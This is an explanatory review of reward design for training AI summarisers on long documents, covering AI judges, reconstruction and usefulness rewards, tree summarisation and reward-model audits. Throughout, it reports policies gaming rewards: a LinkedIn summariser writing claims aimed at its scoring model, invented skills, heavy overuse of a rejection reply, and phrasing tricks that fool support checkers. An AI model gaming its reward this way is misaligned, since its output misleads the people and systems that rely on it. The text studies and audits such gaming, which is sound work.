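A summary can easily score well on keyword coverage, which carries half the weight, by naming topics without reporting the findings. For example, "The report discusses leakage, the measurement method and the second year" contains the right keywords but omits that the new method undermines the headline figure. Zhang and colleagues say that keyword coverage alone leads to longer summaries full of peripheral names, and that the other terms counteract this. Their ablation does not test this claim because it removes stages of training, not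 terms of the reward.

### Scores from an AI judge

Unlike ROUGE, an AI judge can recognise a good paraphrase, but it may also reward qualities that make a summary look good without making it more useful.

*SumOne* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards for training a 2-billion-parameter model to summarise the history of an AI agent, a program that works through a task in many steps, so that the agent can continue from the summary instead of the full record. In one run, an AI judge scored each summary directly. In another, the reward measured how much of the history a second model could reconstruct from the summary. The runs used the same starting model, data, training budget and length penalty.

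| Test (score from 0 to 1) | Before training | Judge's score as reward | Reconstruction as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Software repair | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Questions about past chats, overall | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Questions that combine several chats | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Questions about facts that later changed | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.43 |

The judge's score was a useful reward for both agent tasks, but on questions about past chats it left the summariser worse than before training. That summariser was still by far the best on facts that had changed. The judge may have given higher scores to tidy accounts of the current situation, which would lead the policy to drop older details that matter only when a question connects several chats. This is a guess from the pattern of scores, and the researchers instead blame the vagueness of asking for a single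 judgement of overall quality. The comparison includes neither the judge's scores nor human ratings, so it does not show whether the judge's score kept rising as the summaries got worse.

A rubric makes the judge's task more specific by listing criteria, but a policy can satisfy a loosely worded criterion with a vague statement. If a rubric for the water report requires the summary to mention limitations, "The report notes some limitations" may pass. That sentence would fail if the rubric required the summary to explain that a change of method casts doubt on the fall in leakage, but someone has to find this point on page 31 before they can write the criterion.

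### Text written for the scorer

A policy can also write text addressed to the scoring model. This happened in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, where LinkedIn researchers trained a summariser on about 5,000 tokens of data per member, including profiles and job-search activity. A larger, frozen language model read the summary and a job advert, then predicted whether the member had applied for the job.

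One version of the reward was simply 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Another used the scoring model's confidence:

$$R = (2y-1)\,(\log p_{\text{yes}} - \log p_{\text{no}}),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the member applied and 0 otherwise. The researchers limited $R$ to values between −4 and 6.

Suppose the member did apply and the scoring model already gives "yes" a probability of 60%. A summary that raises this to 99% increases $R$ from 0.4 to 4.6, although the prediction was already correct. The uneven limits on $R$ also create an incentive to push the prediction towards "yes" whether or not the member applied. Half of the training examples were applications, so summaries that always push the probability of "yes" close to 100% receive 6 half the time and −4 the other half, an average of 1, while summaries that leave it at 50% receive 0.

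One published example concerns a fictional system administrator. Under the correct-or-wrong reward, the summary described his skills and listed companies that interested him. Under the confidence reward, the summary called him highly relevant to any job in three broad categories and added that "the relevance score for these job types is extremely high". That statement contains no information about the man, but it may well influence a model that predicts whether he applied.

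The researchers concluded that the confidence reward led the policy to concentrate on job-search activity, which is decisive for the prediction, and neglect most of the other sources. A separate AI judge gave mixed support:

| Judge's score | Correct-or-wrong reward | Confidence reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.5% | 84.7% |
| Coverage of sources | 80.7% | 80.1% |
| Conciseness | 94% | 75% |

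Coverage barely differed, but it measured the share of sources reflected in the summary, so a passing mention may have counted as much as a full account.

Without a length constraint, summaries grew so quickly that the researchers stopped the run. Some summaries also gained an extra paragraph ranking jobs the member might like, which the source data did not always support. A penalty for writing more than one paragraph removed these lists. When a profile contained only a teacher's current role and education, the summariser added "proficiency in Microsoft Office tools". The prediction reward penalises such a guess only if it makes the prediction worse.

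The method worked well for its intended use. With its usual text features, a production model that predicts clicks had an AUC (the probability of ranking a clicked item above an unclicked one) of 0.743. Summaries from a summariser trained on individual predictions raised this to 0.769, while 750 tokens of the raw text gave 0.747. In a two-week live test, replacing hand-built features with summaries increased job applications by 1.2%.

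### Summaries for a search ranker

A second LinkedIn team shortened job adverts for a small language model that ranks them in search results. Behdin, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Large Language Models Serving Systems for Semantic Job Search*, wanted the ranker to behave as if it had read the whole advert. With $p$ for the ranker's probabilities of "match" and "no match" and $L$ for length in tokens, the reward was

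$$R = -D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{summary}}\,\|\,p_{\text{advert}}) - w\left(\frac{L_{\text{summary}}}{L_{\text{advert}}}\right)^2.$$

The KL divergence here compares two outputs of the ranker, not the policy and the reference policy. At $w = 0.4$, cutting a summary from 50% of the advert's length to 7% raises the reward by 0.10, while a fall in the ranker's probability of a match from 80% to 70% lowers it by only 0.03. The policy can therefore increase its reward by dropping details that affect the ranking only slightly.

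With that weight, training shortened the adverts by 93% and lowered ranking quality by 2%. Asking the untrained model for a summary shortened them by 52% and lowered quality by 2.5%. Removing the adverts lowered quality by 9%. Half the adverts were under about 900 tokens, so this evidence comes from a related task, not from long documents.

The trained summariser also tended to write in English when the advert was in another language. Behdin and colleagues point out that the ranker had learned from English adverts and that the summariser's prompt was in English. They consider the summaries valid because the model translates well. The ranker can use an English summary of a Portuguese advert, but the reward does not penalise the summary for being unreadable to a job seeker who reads only Portuguese.

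In *SumRank*, Feng, Liu and Dou (2026) trained a summariser for web search. It summarises a page for a particular query, and a language model then ranks the summary against summaries of nine other pages. The reward is NDCG, a measure of ranking quality that reaches 1 when the most relevant pages come first. To stop the summariser from making irrelevant pages look relevant, they gave it a reward of 1 for writing "No relevant information found" about an irrelevant page. Any other summary of such a page received the NDCG score minus 0.25.

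This safeguard gives the maximum reward to a summary with no content, so the policy might overuse it. Suppose only one of the ten pages is relevant. If the policy rejects that page and it falls to last place, NDCG drops from 1 to 0.29, a loss of 0.71. Rejecting an irrelevant page gains 0.25 if the ranking is otherwise perfect. On these figures, rejection is worthwhile only when a page has less than a 26% chance of being relevant. However, GRPO rescales each group's rewards, which removes the difference in size between the loss and the gain and moves the break-even point to about 50%.

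The trained models rejected 87.5% to 88.9% of pages. Many of these rejections may be correct, because the pages were the top 100 results of a simple keyword search and most were probably irrelevant. When the researchers removed the instruction about rejection from the 7-billion-parameter model's prompt, its rejection rate fell to 84.8% and ranking quality rose from 57.3 to 58.1 on a 100-point scale, which suggests that it may have been rejecting some relevant pages. The 3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse without the instruction. Feng and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that the larger model had learned to judge relevance for itself.

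Reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's ranking quality from 54.9 to 56.8, so the reward improved search. The test ranker came from the same model family as the training ranker, so this is weak evidence that the summaries suit other rankers.

### Rewarding reconstruction

SumRank can discard everything that does not help with the query. SumOne has to write its summary before anyone knows what the agent will need, so its main reward encourages the policy to preserve as much information as possible.

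During training, a program divides the history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them. A frozen language model tries to reconstruct the hidden blocks from the summary and the visible context. An AI judge compares each reconstruction with the original and gives two scores: recall $r_i$, the share of the original that the model recovered, and precision $p_i$, the share of the reconstruction that the original supports. For a summary $S$ and a set $\Omega$ of hidden blocks, the reward is

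$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}(r_i+p_i) - \lambda\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}},$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the largest permitted length. The judge has a much narrower job than rating overall quality, because it can check each reconstruction against the correct text.

The weakness of this reward is that it weights information by how much of the text it occupies. The water report would make about 45 blocks, so if the caveat on page 31 accounts for 5% of its block's content, recovering it raises the average recall by about 0.001. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the value that worked best, a 30-token sentence about the caveat lowers the reward by 0.0015 if the limit is 2,000 tokens. Unless the sentence also improves precision, the policy gets a higher reward by leaving it out. If the report repeats the headline figure often, including that figure in the summary also adds little reward, because the reconstructing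 model will usually find it in a visible block.

How much text is hidden matters for the same reason. With only a quarter of the blocks hidden, the reconstructing model could rely on the visible text, and the summariser performed worse. Hiding three quarters also hurt performance, probably because reconstruction became too hard to provide a clear signal.

SumOne did better than CoMem, a summariser trained on the behaviour of the agent that uses it. The gap was small on software repair (0.59 against 0.57) and large on web research (0.48 against 0.32). This fits the idea that a reward tied to one agent's behaviour carries over less well, although the two methods differ in other ways. The training histories were up to 32,000 tokens long, but they recorded web searches and coding sessions, so applying the results to reports or judgments is an inference.

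### When usefulness is the goal

A usefulness reward comes close to the true goal when the model that scores summaries in training is also the only one that uses them after deployment, and for the same task. The job-advert summariser nearly meets this condition. Only the ranker uses its output, so a summary in English succeeds if it leaves the ranking unchanged. But the reward treats the ranker's response to the full advert as correct, so if the ranker ranks an advert wrongly, a summary that would lead to the right ranking earns less reward.

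The same reward becomes a proxy once the summary has another reader or another use. LinkedIn's researchers wanted people as well as models to be able to read their member summaries. Twenty employees rated the summaries of themselves at about 4 out of 5 for both content and accuracy. This is encouraging, but a small group of volunteers may miss errors that are rare or affect only some members. A reward for predicting a patient's outcome from a summary of their record would also become a proxy if a doctor relied on the summary for anything else.

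Changing the reader is a practical way to test for this. In the SumOne study, Zhang and colleagues gave the same summariser to agents built on four other language models. On software repair, all four did better with its summaries than with their own. The Gemini 3.7 Flash agent, for instance, solved 55% of tasks with those summaries, 52% with its own and 63% when it kept the full history. The improvement did not depend on one agent, though every reader was a language model.

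If councillors are deciding whether to let the company raise its prices, they need anything in the water report that could change their minds, so the score on a quiz answered from the summary is only a proxy. The score would be the true goal if they needed only the answers to the quiz questions.

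## What changes when the source is long

When the source is a 40-page report, the evaluator usually relies on only part of it, so two summaries that differ only in how they treat the rest get the same score. The usual notation for a reward, $r(x,y)$, implies that the evaluator takes in the whole source $x$ along with the summary $y$, which is nearly true for a Reddit post. People, reward models and checkers rely on different parts of a long source, so each makes a different shortcut possible.

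### What raters can afford to read

In the book study by Wu and colleagues, labellers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than an hour to summarise it. They could read a 600-token passage in about 2.5 minutes and compare two summaries of it in another 1.5. The researchers estimated that in the time needed for 100,000 such small tasks, labellers could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

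A rater who has only skimmed the source can still tell whether a summary is fluent and specific, and can look up one or two of its claims. Training on such ratings can therefore reward the policy for making its summaries look complete. A summary of the water report that ends "The audit found no other significant problems" sounds thorough, but only someone who has read all 40 pages can tell whether that sentence is true. No experiment described here measured this effect on long documents, but Ziegler and colleagues suspected that their labellers took a similar shortcut even with short documents, by checking for copying.

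### Reward models beyond their usual length

A reward model can receive a long document and still fail to use it. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to measure this. It contains 1,000 pairs of responses and 900 rankings of two to four responses, across seven tasks with sources of up to 128,000 tokens. For the 200 summary pairs, models summarised documents that the researchers had truncated to different degrees. The researchers used ROUGE-L to label the better summary in each pair, so the labels are only as good as that metric. These pairs come close to testing for omissions, because a summary of a truncated document cannot report what was in the missing part.

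These are the percentages of pairs judged correctly, by source length in tokens. The last column covers summary pairs of all lengths.

| Model | 4K | 16K | 32K | 128K | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65.4 | 27.4 | 16.8 | 0.8 | 43.0 |
| The same, retrained | 65.4 | 54.8 | 48.2 | 73.9 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9 | 34.9 | 23.4 | 25.2 | 45.0 |
| The same, retrained | 60.3 | 55.5 | 53.3 | 87.0 | 68.0 |
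| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9 | 44.5 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 80.9 | 57.5 |

Con-J, a reward model with a 32,000-token limit, scored 0.8% at 128,000 tokens. Random guessing would score 50%, so poor judgement alone cannot explain this result, and Con-J must rarely have given a usable verdict. Tang and colleagues read the models' outputs and found that many ignored the required format or gave an explanation that contradicted the verdict.

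If the reward model's verdicts are missing or random, training effort is mostly wasted, because the policy has nothing consistent to exploit. Consistent scores based on the summary alone are worse. Tang and colleagues also found judgements that did not take the source into account, which they attribute to reward models' focus on qualities of the response itself, such as helpfulness and safety. A policy trained on such scores can raise its reward through style, whatever the source contains.

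Reported accuracy on single-document questions and synthetic reasoning problems falls below 50% once sources exceed 4,000 tokens, though the table contains exceptions. The mix of tasks also changes with length. Gemini's accuracy on the 140 safety pairs was only 37.9%, and 107 of those pairs are in the shortest group, which may partly explain why it seems to improve on longer sources.

### Training a reward model on long sources

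The remedy in *LongRM* has two stages. The first trains the model to judge responses soundly when given the whole source. To make the training examples, the researchers select the passages that matter for a comparison and have a strong model judge the responses from those passages alone. They then restore the rest of the source, so the model in training has to reach the same judgment from the full text.

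The second stage trains the model to give explanations that agree with its verdicts. Several strong models score each response separately, and a majority vote decides which verdicts and explanations are preferred. A variant of DPO then raises the probability of the consistent explanations. Training an 8-billion-parameter model this way took at most 36 hours on eight GPUs.

Accuracy on summary pairs rose by 20 points or more for Con-J, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. On an older benchmark with short texts, Con-J's accuracy stayed at about 84%, while Qwen3-8B's fell from 81.5% to 78.1%. Across all tasks, including the rankings, the best retrained model averaged 43.9%, while random choice would average 37.5%.

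Reward models that output only a number gained about 2 points. They have no answer format to get wrong, so part of the larger gains elsewhere may come from producing valid answers more often.

The training data for summaries was also easier than a real report, because the researchers hid a short text in a longer synthetic document, whereas a report has important material on many pages. They then tested the retrained Con-J by using it to choose the better of two outputs for each of 4,000 prompts. Training a model on the chosen outputs improved its results on other long-document tasks, and a short-context reward model did not provide the same benefit. Choosing between two outputs is very light optimisation, so the test doesn't show whether a policy could exploit the retrained Con-J.

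### Newer judges, and evidence in the middle

Recent general-purpose models do better. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested several judges on 243 items from the same benchmark. Some were decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text, so they take little compute to run.

| Judge | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 84.7 | 84.7 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 82.7 |
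| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 71.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 | 73.0 |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 78.0 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 61.0 | 70.8 |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 76.3 | 66.1 | 39.6 | 19.5 | 45.9 |

GPT-5.6's scores do not collapse up to 32,000 tokens. Each length has only 41 to 59 items, except 64,000 tokens, which has nine, so differences of several points may be due to chance. The low scores for d1-ultra on long sources largely reflect its 32,000-token limit, because inputs over the limit were rejected and counted as errors. d1-ultra was the most accurate of the 14 decision models on a benchmark of short texts, but a developer who chose it as a judge for that reason would get a poor reward signal for long reports.

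The benchmark is also easier than judging a policy's own summaries, because Tang and colleagues chose pairs in which the better response typically scored 40% to 80% higher on an automatic metric. GRPO compares summaries that one policy wrote for the same source, and these may differ by a single caveat.

A judge's accuracy depends on where the evidence lies as well as on the length of the source. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that Jev's accuracy on questions about long texts fell from 93.5% at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000. In a separate test with one supporting sentence per question, Jev, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 all did worst when that sentence was near the middle. A summariser trained against a judge with this weakness could cover the opening and the conclusions and neglect the middle. This is an inference from question answering, and a judge looking for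 omissions has no question to direct its search.

### Checking one piece at a time

Many support checkers cannot process a whole report, so a program first selects the passages to check. In the procedure that Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, examined, the program finds the $K$ source sentences most similar to a summary sentence $s$ and adds their neighbours to form snippets $d_1,\dots,d_K$. A checker $M$ scores the sentence against each snippet, and the program keeps the best result:

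$$\text{score}(s) = \max_{k \le K} M(s, d_k).$$

The summary's score is the average over its sentences.

Taking the maximum score across passages discards contrary evidence. The claim "Leakage fell by a fifth" matches page 2 of the water report and passes. Even if the program also retrieves the contrary evidence on page 31, a low score there cannot reduce the maximum. The summary's wording also determines which passages the program retrieves, so a policy can influence the search by copying phrases from a page that supports its claim.

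Checking a sentence against more snippets also raises the chance of a false pass. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts an unsupported sentence 2% of the time for any one snippet, with independent errors. With ten snippets, the sentence passes 18% of the time. If the checker went through the whole water report in 60 pieces of 300 words, the sentence would pass 70% of the time.

Scores also depend on the size of the snippets. The checker AlignScore gave the same summaries of European Court of Human Rights judgments an average of 0.36 when each snippet was a single sentence and 0.64 when it included two neighbouring sentences on each side. Mujahid and colleagues did not compare the scores with human judgements, so larger snippets may have made the checker more accurate or merely more lenient.

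The same study measured how closely each summary sentence resembled the source as a whole. In legal judgments and science fiction stories, sentences that resembled many parts of the source scored lower, probably because the evidence for a broad claim is scattered. In a collection of computer science papers they scored higher, perhaps because several papers repeated the same claim. When a checker penalises broad claims, a policy can raise its score by listing isolated facts and omitting the conclusion that connects them. It can also learn phrasings that score higher, since rewording a summary without changing its meaning often changed its score.

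### Why omissions are harder to see than false statements

False statements are easier for a rater to find than omissions. If a summary says that leakage fell by a third, a rater can search the report for "leakage" and find the correct figure. When a caveat is missing, the rater has no term to search for. Checking the nine sentences of the good summary takes nine searches, but finding everything it left out means reading 40 pages and deciding which omissions matter.

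Zhang and colleagues found that omission of key information was the main failure in their early experiments with documents of up to 64,000 tokens, so they gave keyword coverage half the weight in their reward. Their reference summaries may also omit key information. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced them by summarising each document in pieces of about 3,000 tokens and then merging the results with a list of topics and key entities.

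If the merging step drops a caveat from the reference, comparing the policy's summary with the reference won't show that the caveat is missing. A summariser that includes the caveat gets no credit for it from the reward's ROUGE term and may lose points on claim precision.

### A book as a tree of summaries

Wu and colleagues avoided the 12-hour reading by dividing each book into a tree of small tasks, first summarising passages and then summarising the summaries. They trained versions of GPT-3 with 6 and 175 billion parameters, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. An average book had about 200 passages. Each second-level summary combined 10 to 13 passage summaries, and each higher one combined up to eight, which usually gave four levels in all. To help the model follow the story, each input also included as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit.

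The training closely followed the method of Stiennon and colleagues, with a separate reward for every summary in the tree. Most runs used a KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.02, which the researchers chose to keep the divergence within a range they considered reasonable. They also tried 0.01 and 0.03 early on. Training began with the opening passages, then added the first group of passages and its combined summary, and finally covered the whole tree.

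For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote a summary and rated the other summaries on a seven-point scale. More than 5% of the best 175-billion-parameter model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than the human ones. Reinforcement learning clearly beat imitation alone for the larger model, so the rewards for small tasks improved summaries of whole books.

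During training, however, labellers judged each summary only against its direct input, which above the lowest level was a set of the model's own summaries. Wu and colleagues would have liked labellers to consult the book as well, so that the score at the top level reflected the true goal. They decided against it because of the models' short context, the extra infrastructure and the harder work for labellers.

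### How a rewarded error travels upward

In one of the study's examples, from *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks the heroine for her hand. The chapter makes clear that he means a dance, but the passage by itself doesn't, so the model wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. The researchers report the error only at this lowest level, but their rules show what would happen next.

Suppose a summary reports a marriage proposal where the passage describes a dance. A labeller who sees only the passage may accept the mistake and give the summary a good score. At the next level, the proposal is probably the most important event among a dozen short summaries. The guidelines penalise leaving out important details, so a summary that mentions the proposal scores higher than one that doesn't. The same happens at each higher level, where nothing in the input mentions a dance.

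If a reader noticed an error that the top-level summary had taken from a lower-level one, the top-level summary would be penalised even though it had reported its input correctly. Each summary had its own reward, so the penalty would not reach the summary where the error began.

Omissions also carry over into higher-level summaries. If each level keeps an important detail 80% of the time, the detail survives four levels only 41% of the time. Labellers above the level where it disappeared cannot know that it is missing. Some omissions are correct when they are made. In a mystery novel, a detail may look trivial until the last chapter explains it, and by then the summary of its chapter has already dropped it. Whole-book summaries received much lower ratings than the individual tasks, which Wu and colleagues attributed to accumulated errors.

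A tree also has an advantage over a single pass. Cutting the water report into 600-token passages would give about 40, and the passage with the caveat would get its own summary and its own reward, so the summariser could not ignore that page. However, the earlier summaries that fit beside the passage would cover roughly the previous ten to thirteen pages, which leaves out the headline on page 2. Without seeing the headline it undermines, a labeller might think the change of measurement was a minor technical point.

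### When the model changes its own inputs

Each round of training also changes the summaries that the model receives at the next level up. The policy and the reward model then work on inputs unlike those in their training data, a problem known as auto-induced distributional shift. Wu and colleagues say the shift is worse higher in the tree and later in the book, but they did not measure it. Even so, extra training on the passages generally improved ratings one level up, presumably because the benefit of better inputs outweighed the harm from their being unfamiliar.

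The KL penalty misses much of this shift because it compares the policy and the reference policy on the same input. If the lower summaries change, both models receive the changed text, and their divergence at the next level can stay small. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence of the whole tree is the sum of the divergences at its nodes. If each of 220 summaries diverges by 5 nats, the total is 1,100 nats. This total, not the 5 nats at the top, limits how far the final summary can move from what the reference policy would have produced with its own tree.

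Reusing trained policies weakens the penalty in another way. The team considered starting each round of reinforcement learning from the previous round's policy and also using that policy as the reference. At some point the model began to strongly favour summaries that started with "[X] reflects", where X was a character's name. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning was reducing variety in unhelpful ways, and from then on they used the latest supervised policy as both the starting point and the reference.

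The closed-form optimum shows how a small preference can build up. If every round reaches its optimum and takes the result as the next reference, the policy after $k$ rounds is

$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r_1(x,y)+\dots+r_k(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

If the reward stays the same, $k$ rounds at $\beta$ have the same effect as one round at $\beta/k$. Suppose 1% of summaries begin "[X] reflects" and the reward model scores those summaries 0.02 points higher than the rest. At $\beta = 0.02$, one round raises their share to 2.7%, and five rounds raise it to 60%. Wu and colleagues did not test whether their reward model scored the phrase higher, so this is a plausible but unconfirmed case of metric gaming.

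### The model that got worse

The last 175-billion-parameter model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, and labellers gave it lower ratings at every level. The researchers could not explain the decline, though it may look like overoptimisation.

The researchers considered several possible causes. They had done little tuning at this size because of the cost. Comparisons at higher levels were noisy, and labellers agreed less often when the input summaries were incoherent. Only about a third of the training tasks came from the lowest level, although most of a book's summaries are there. Consistent with this imbalance, an earlier full-tree model had become worse at low levels and better at high ones. The imbalance does not easily explain why a model would be worse at every level, though the researchers note that poor lower-level summaries could have hidden an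 improvement higher up.

The supervised model and the reward model had not become much worse on lower-level tasks, so the researchers suspected the reinforcement learning. They could not rule out a bug, chance variation between runs, or a reward model that became less reliable as the policy changed. The study does not plot reward against human ratings during the run, so it cannot show overoptimisation.

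### Do longer context windows remove the problem?

When a model reads a whole document and writes one summary, errors can't spread through intermediate summaries. Zhang and colleagues trained their summariser this way, with one reward per summary and a KL penalty towards the supervised model. But much of the chunking now happens in the reward instead. Zhang and colleagues' references come from summaries of pieces, the checkers that Mujahid and colleagues tested use retrieved snippets, and the SumOne reward reconstructs 512-token blocks.

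Longer windows also allow a tree with fewer levels, which reduces the errors that come from merging. A typical novel from the book study would split into four or five passages of 30,000 tokens and need only one merge. But each human comparison would take much longer. At the labellers' pace of 2.5 minutes per 600 tokens, reading one passage would take about two hours.

A model may use a long source poorly even when the source fits in its context window. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), researchers inserted unrelated essay text between the evidence and the question. On one task, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by more than half from a baseline of 96%, while its score for retrieving the evidence fell by only 8%. The paper tested small, older models, and GPT-5.6's steady results suggest that the problem is shrinking. But a judge of summaries still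 has to recognise when a passage late in the document undermines an earlier one, which takes more than retrieving both.

Some developers avoid the difficulty by choosing tasks with short answers. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on long texts in which, for some tasks, an AI judge compares the model's final answer with a standard answer. The judge therefore does not need the source, but summarisation has no such standard answer to compare against.

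Longer context windows help with the clearest failure, in which the reward model never receives part of the document. But human raters still read no faster, so a developer can have a reward model that reads every page and too few careful human ratings to find out when its scores are wrong.

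## How audits detect gaming

Developers with few careful human ratings can use them in a reward-model audit to answer two questions: whether the model gives higher scores for features that don't make summaries better, and whether training has made those features more common. They can answer the first before training starts by editing summaries and comparing the scores before and after each edit. To answer the second, they need to take measurements during training and use evaluators that played no part in it.

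### Editing summaries before training

A controlled-edit test uses pairs of summaries that differ in one known way, with one version clearly better. The auditor computes how often the reward model scores the better version higher.

Stiennon and colleagues ran several tests of their reward model using edited summaries. In one, they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, such as by changing "she left him" to "he left her". The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. In another, labellers made small edits to improve existing summaries, and other people compared the two versions without knowing which was edited. The model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, and people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, however, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred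 it 76.4% of the time.

The human figure matters because people also favoured the edits that added words. A fuller breakdown, with slightly different totals, gives:

| Improving edit | Reward model prefers it | People prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Made the summary longer | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| Made the summary shorter | 66.0% | 76.2% |

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, a 2026 paper on AI judges, defines length bias as a judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. The reward model's bias is 23 points and people's is 12, so about half of the model's bias could reflect human preferences. By the same measure, the two-headed reward model of Chen and colleagues reduced length bias only from 48 points to 37.

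Stiennon and colleagues also built pairs with obvious faults. These are the percentages of pairs in which each reward model chose the better text:

| Better text | Worse text | 1.3B model | 6.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title of the post | Title of a random post | 97.4 | 98.5 |
| First three sentences | The same sentences, shuffled | 68.1 | 75.5 |
| Title of the post | The same title twice | 84.6 | 58.4 |
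| Human-written summary | The same, plus "What should I do?" | 34.3 | 74.5 |

The last row covers a forum where people share embarrassing stories without asking for advice. The smaller model preferred the pointless question about two-thirds of the time, possibly because the question belongs in good summaries of many other posts. The larger model mostly avoided that mistake but was much worse at rejecting a repeated title. Developers therefore have to rerun all the tests when they replace a reward model with a larger one.

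Edit tests detect only the exploits that somebody thought to test for. They also start from ordinary summaries, but a trained policy may write text unlike any of them. The tests are therefore worth repeating on the policy's own summaries as training proceeds.

### Edits for a long source

With a long source, an edit test should also reveal whether the reward depends on the distant pages. Here is how an auditor could adapt the tests to the good summary of the water report:

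| Test | Change | Bad result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Restate the leakage figure twice | Score rises | Padding with new but trivial facts |
| Copying | Replace a sentence with one from the report that has the same content | Score rises | Close paraphrase |
| Deletion | Remove the caveat from page 31 | Score does not fall | Omissions the auditor doesn't know about |
| Reordering | Separate the caveat from the finding it qualifies | Score does not fall | Bad order within a sentence |
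| Source change | Keep the summary but delete page 31 from the report | Score does not fall | Neglect of other pages |

The deletion test needs a control, because removing any sentence makes the summary shorter. Suppose the score drops by 0.30 when the auditor removes the caveat and by 0.28 when the auditor removes a trivial sentence of the same length. Almost all of the first drop is then due to length. Changing the source so that it no longer supports the caveat avoids this problem, because the summary stays the same. Repeating this test with facts from the beginning, middle and end of the report would show whether the reward is less sensitive to changes in the middle.

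Language models can produce edited pairs easily. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) starts from 300 preference pairs and compares the scores of rewrites that have the same content but different lengths. An auditor using this method should check some of the rewrites by hand, because a model that shortens a summary may also drop a fact. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses reWordBench, a benchmark built from 28 changes meant to preserve meaning, one of which converts the text to speech and back. The summary pairs in the *LongRM* benchmark are less suitable, because the two texts in a pair can differ in many ways.

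### Separating a weakness from noise

Scores shift a little after almost any edit, so an auditor needs to know whether a shift is systematic. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, treat this as a statistical test. For each pair $i$, let $p_i$ be the probability the reward model gives to the preferred response winning, $p_i'$ the same probability after the edit, and $d_i = p_i - p_i'$ the loss of confidence. The effect size is

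$$e = \frac{\text{mean}(d)}{\text{std}(d)}.$$

If the edit had no systematic effect, gains and losses of confidence would be equally likely. The test therefore flips the signs of the $d_i$ at random many times and counts how often the resulting loss is at least as strong as the observed one. If this happens $c$ times in $B$ trials, the p-value is $(c+1)/(B+1)$. The reward model fails if the p-value is low and the effect is larger than a tolerance chosen in advance. An average loss of 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.20 gives an effect size of 0.2, which is just about detectable with 100 pairs.

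Testing a reward model on many edits makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent tests at the 5% significance level, a sound model has a 40% chance of failing at least one. Zang and colleagues therefore apply a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the failures.

One audit tested 26 reward models with ten kinds of edit. On chat data, replacing words with synonyms significantly reduced the confidence of 20 models, while lengthening the responses did so for only four. The other 22 may still have a length bias, because the framework allows an edit to change both responses in a pair. If both grow by the same amount, any bonus for length cancels out of the difference. To test a summary reward for length bias, an auditor should lengthen only the worse summary.

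Zang and colleagues took five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk and trained two policies against each, one on clean data and one on data with noisy prompts and altered response styles. GPT-5 compared the two policies. The higher the reward model's measured risk, the worse the policy trained on altered data did against the one trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.881. Choosing models from the two extremes tends to strengthen such a correlation. The experiment also tested robustness to altered training data, not resistance to gaming, and the audits covered chat, mathematics, code and safety but not summarisation.

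Corrections for length bias also need auditing. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 between reward and length in reward models whose training was meant to remove length bias. A further correction to the scores raised one of these correlations from 0.37 to 0.44 and did not significantly lower any. Some correlation is legitimate if longer responses are better, but a rise after a correction is a reason to repeat the padding test.

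### Watching the policy during training

In the main test during training, the auditor scores the policy's summaries of the same documents at every checkpoint, using both the proxy and the gold standard, and plots both scores against KL divergence. A falling gold curve reveals overoptimisation, but the test misses gaming when real improvements still outweigh its effect on the gold score.

Small falls in quality take many ratings to detect. Suppose people prefer the policy's summaries to the references 65% of the time at one checkpoint and 60% at the next. With separate samples, the auditor needs about 720 comparisons per checkpoint before a fall of that size is statistically significant. Each report takes more than an hour to read, so few teams can collect that many. They can reduce the reading time by having each reader judge summaries from several checkpoints after reading the report once.

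The gold standard can also change during a long project. Stiennon and colleagues checked for this by including comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. A change in how often labellers preferred the supervised model would have meant their standards were drifting. The rate stayed roughly constant.

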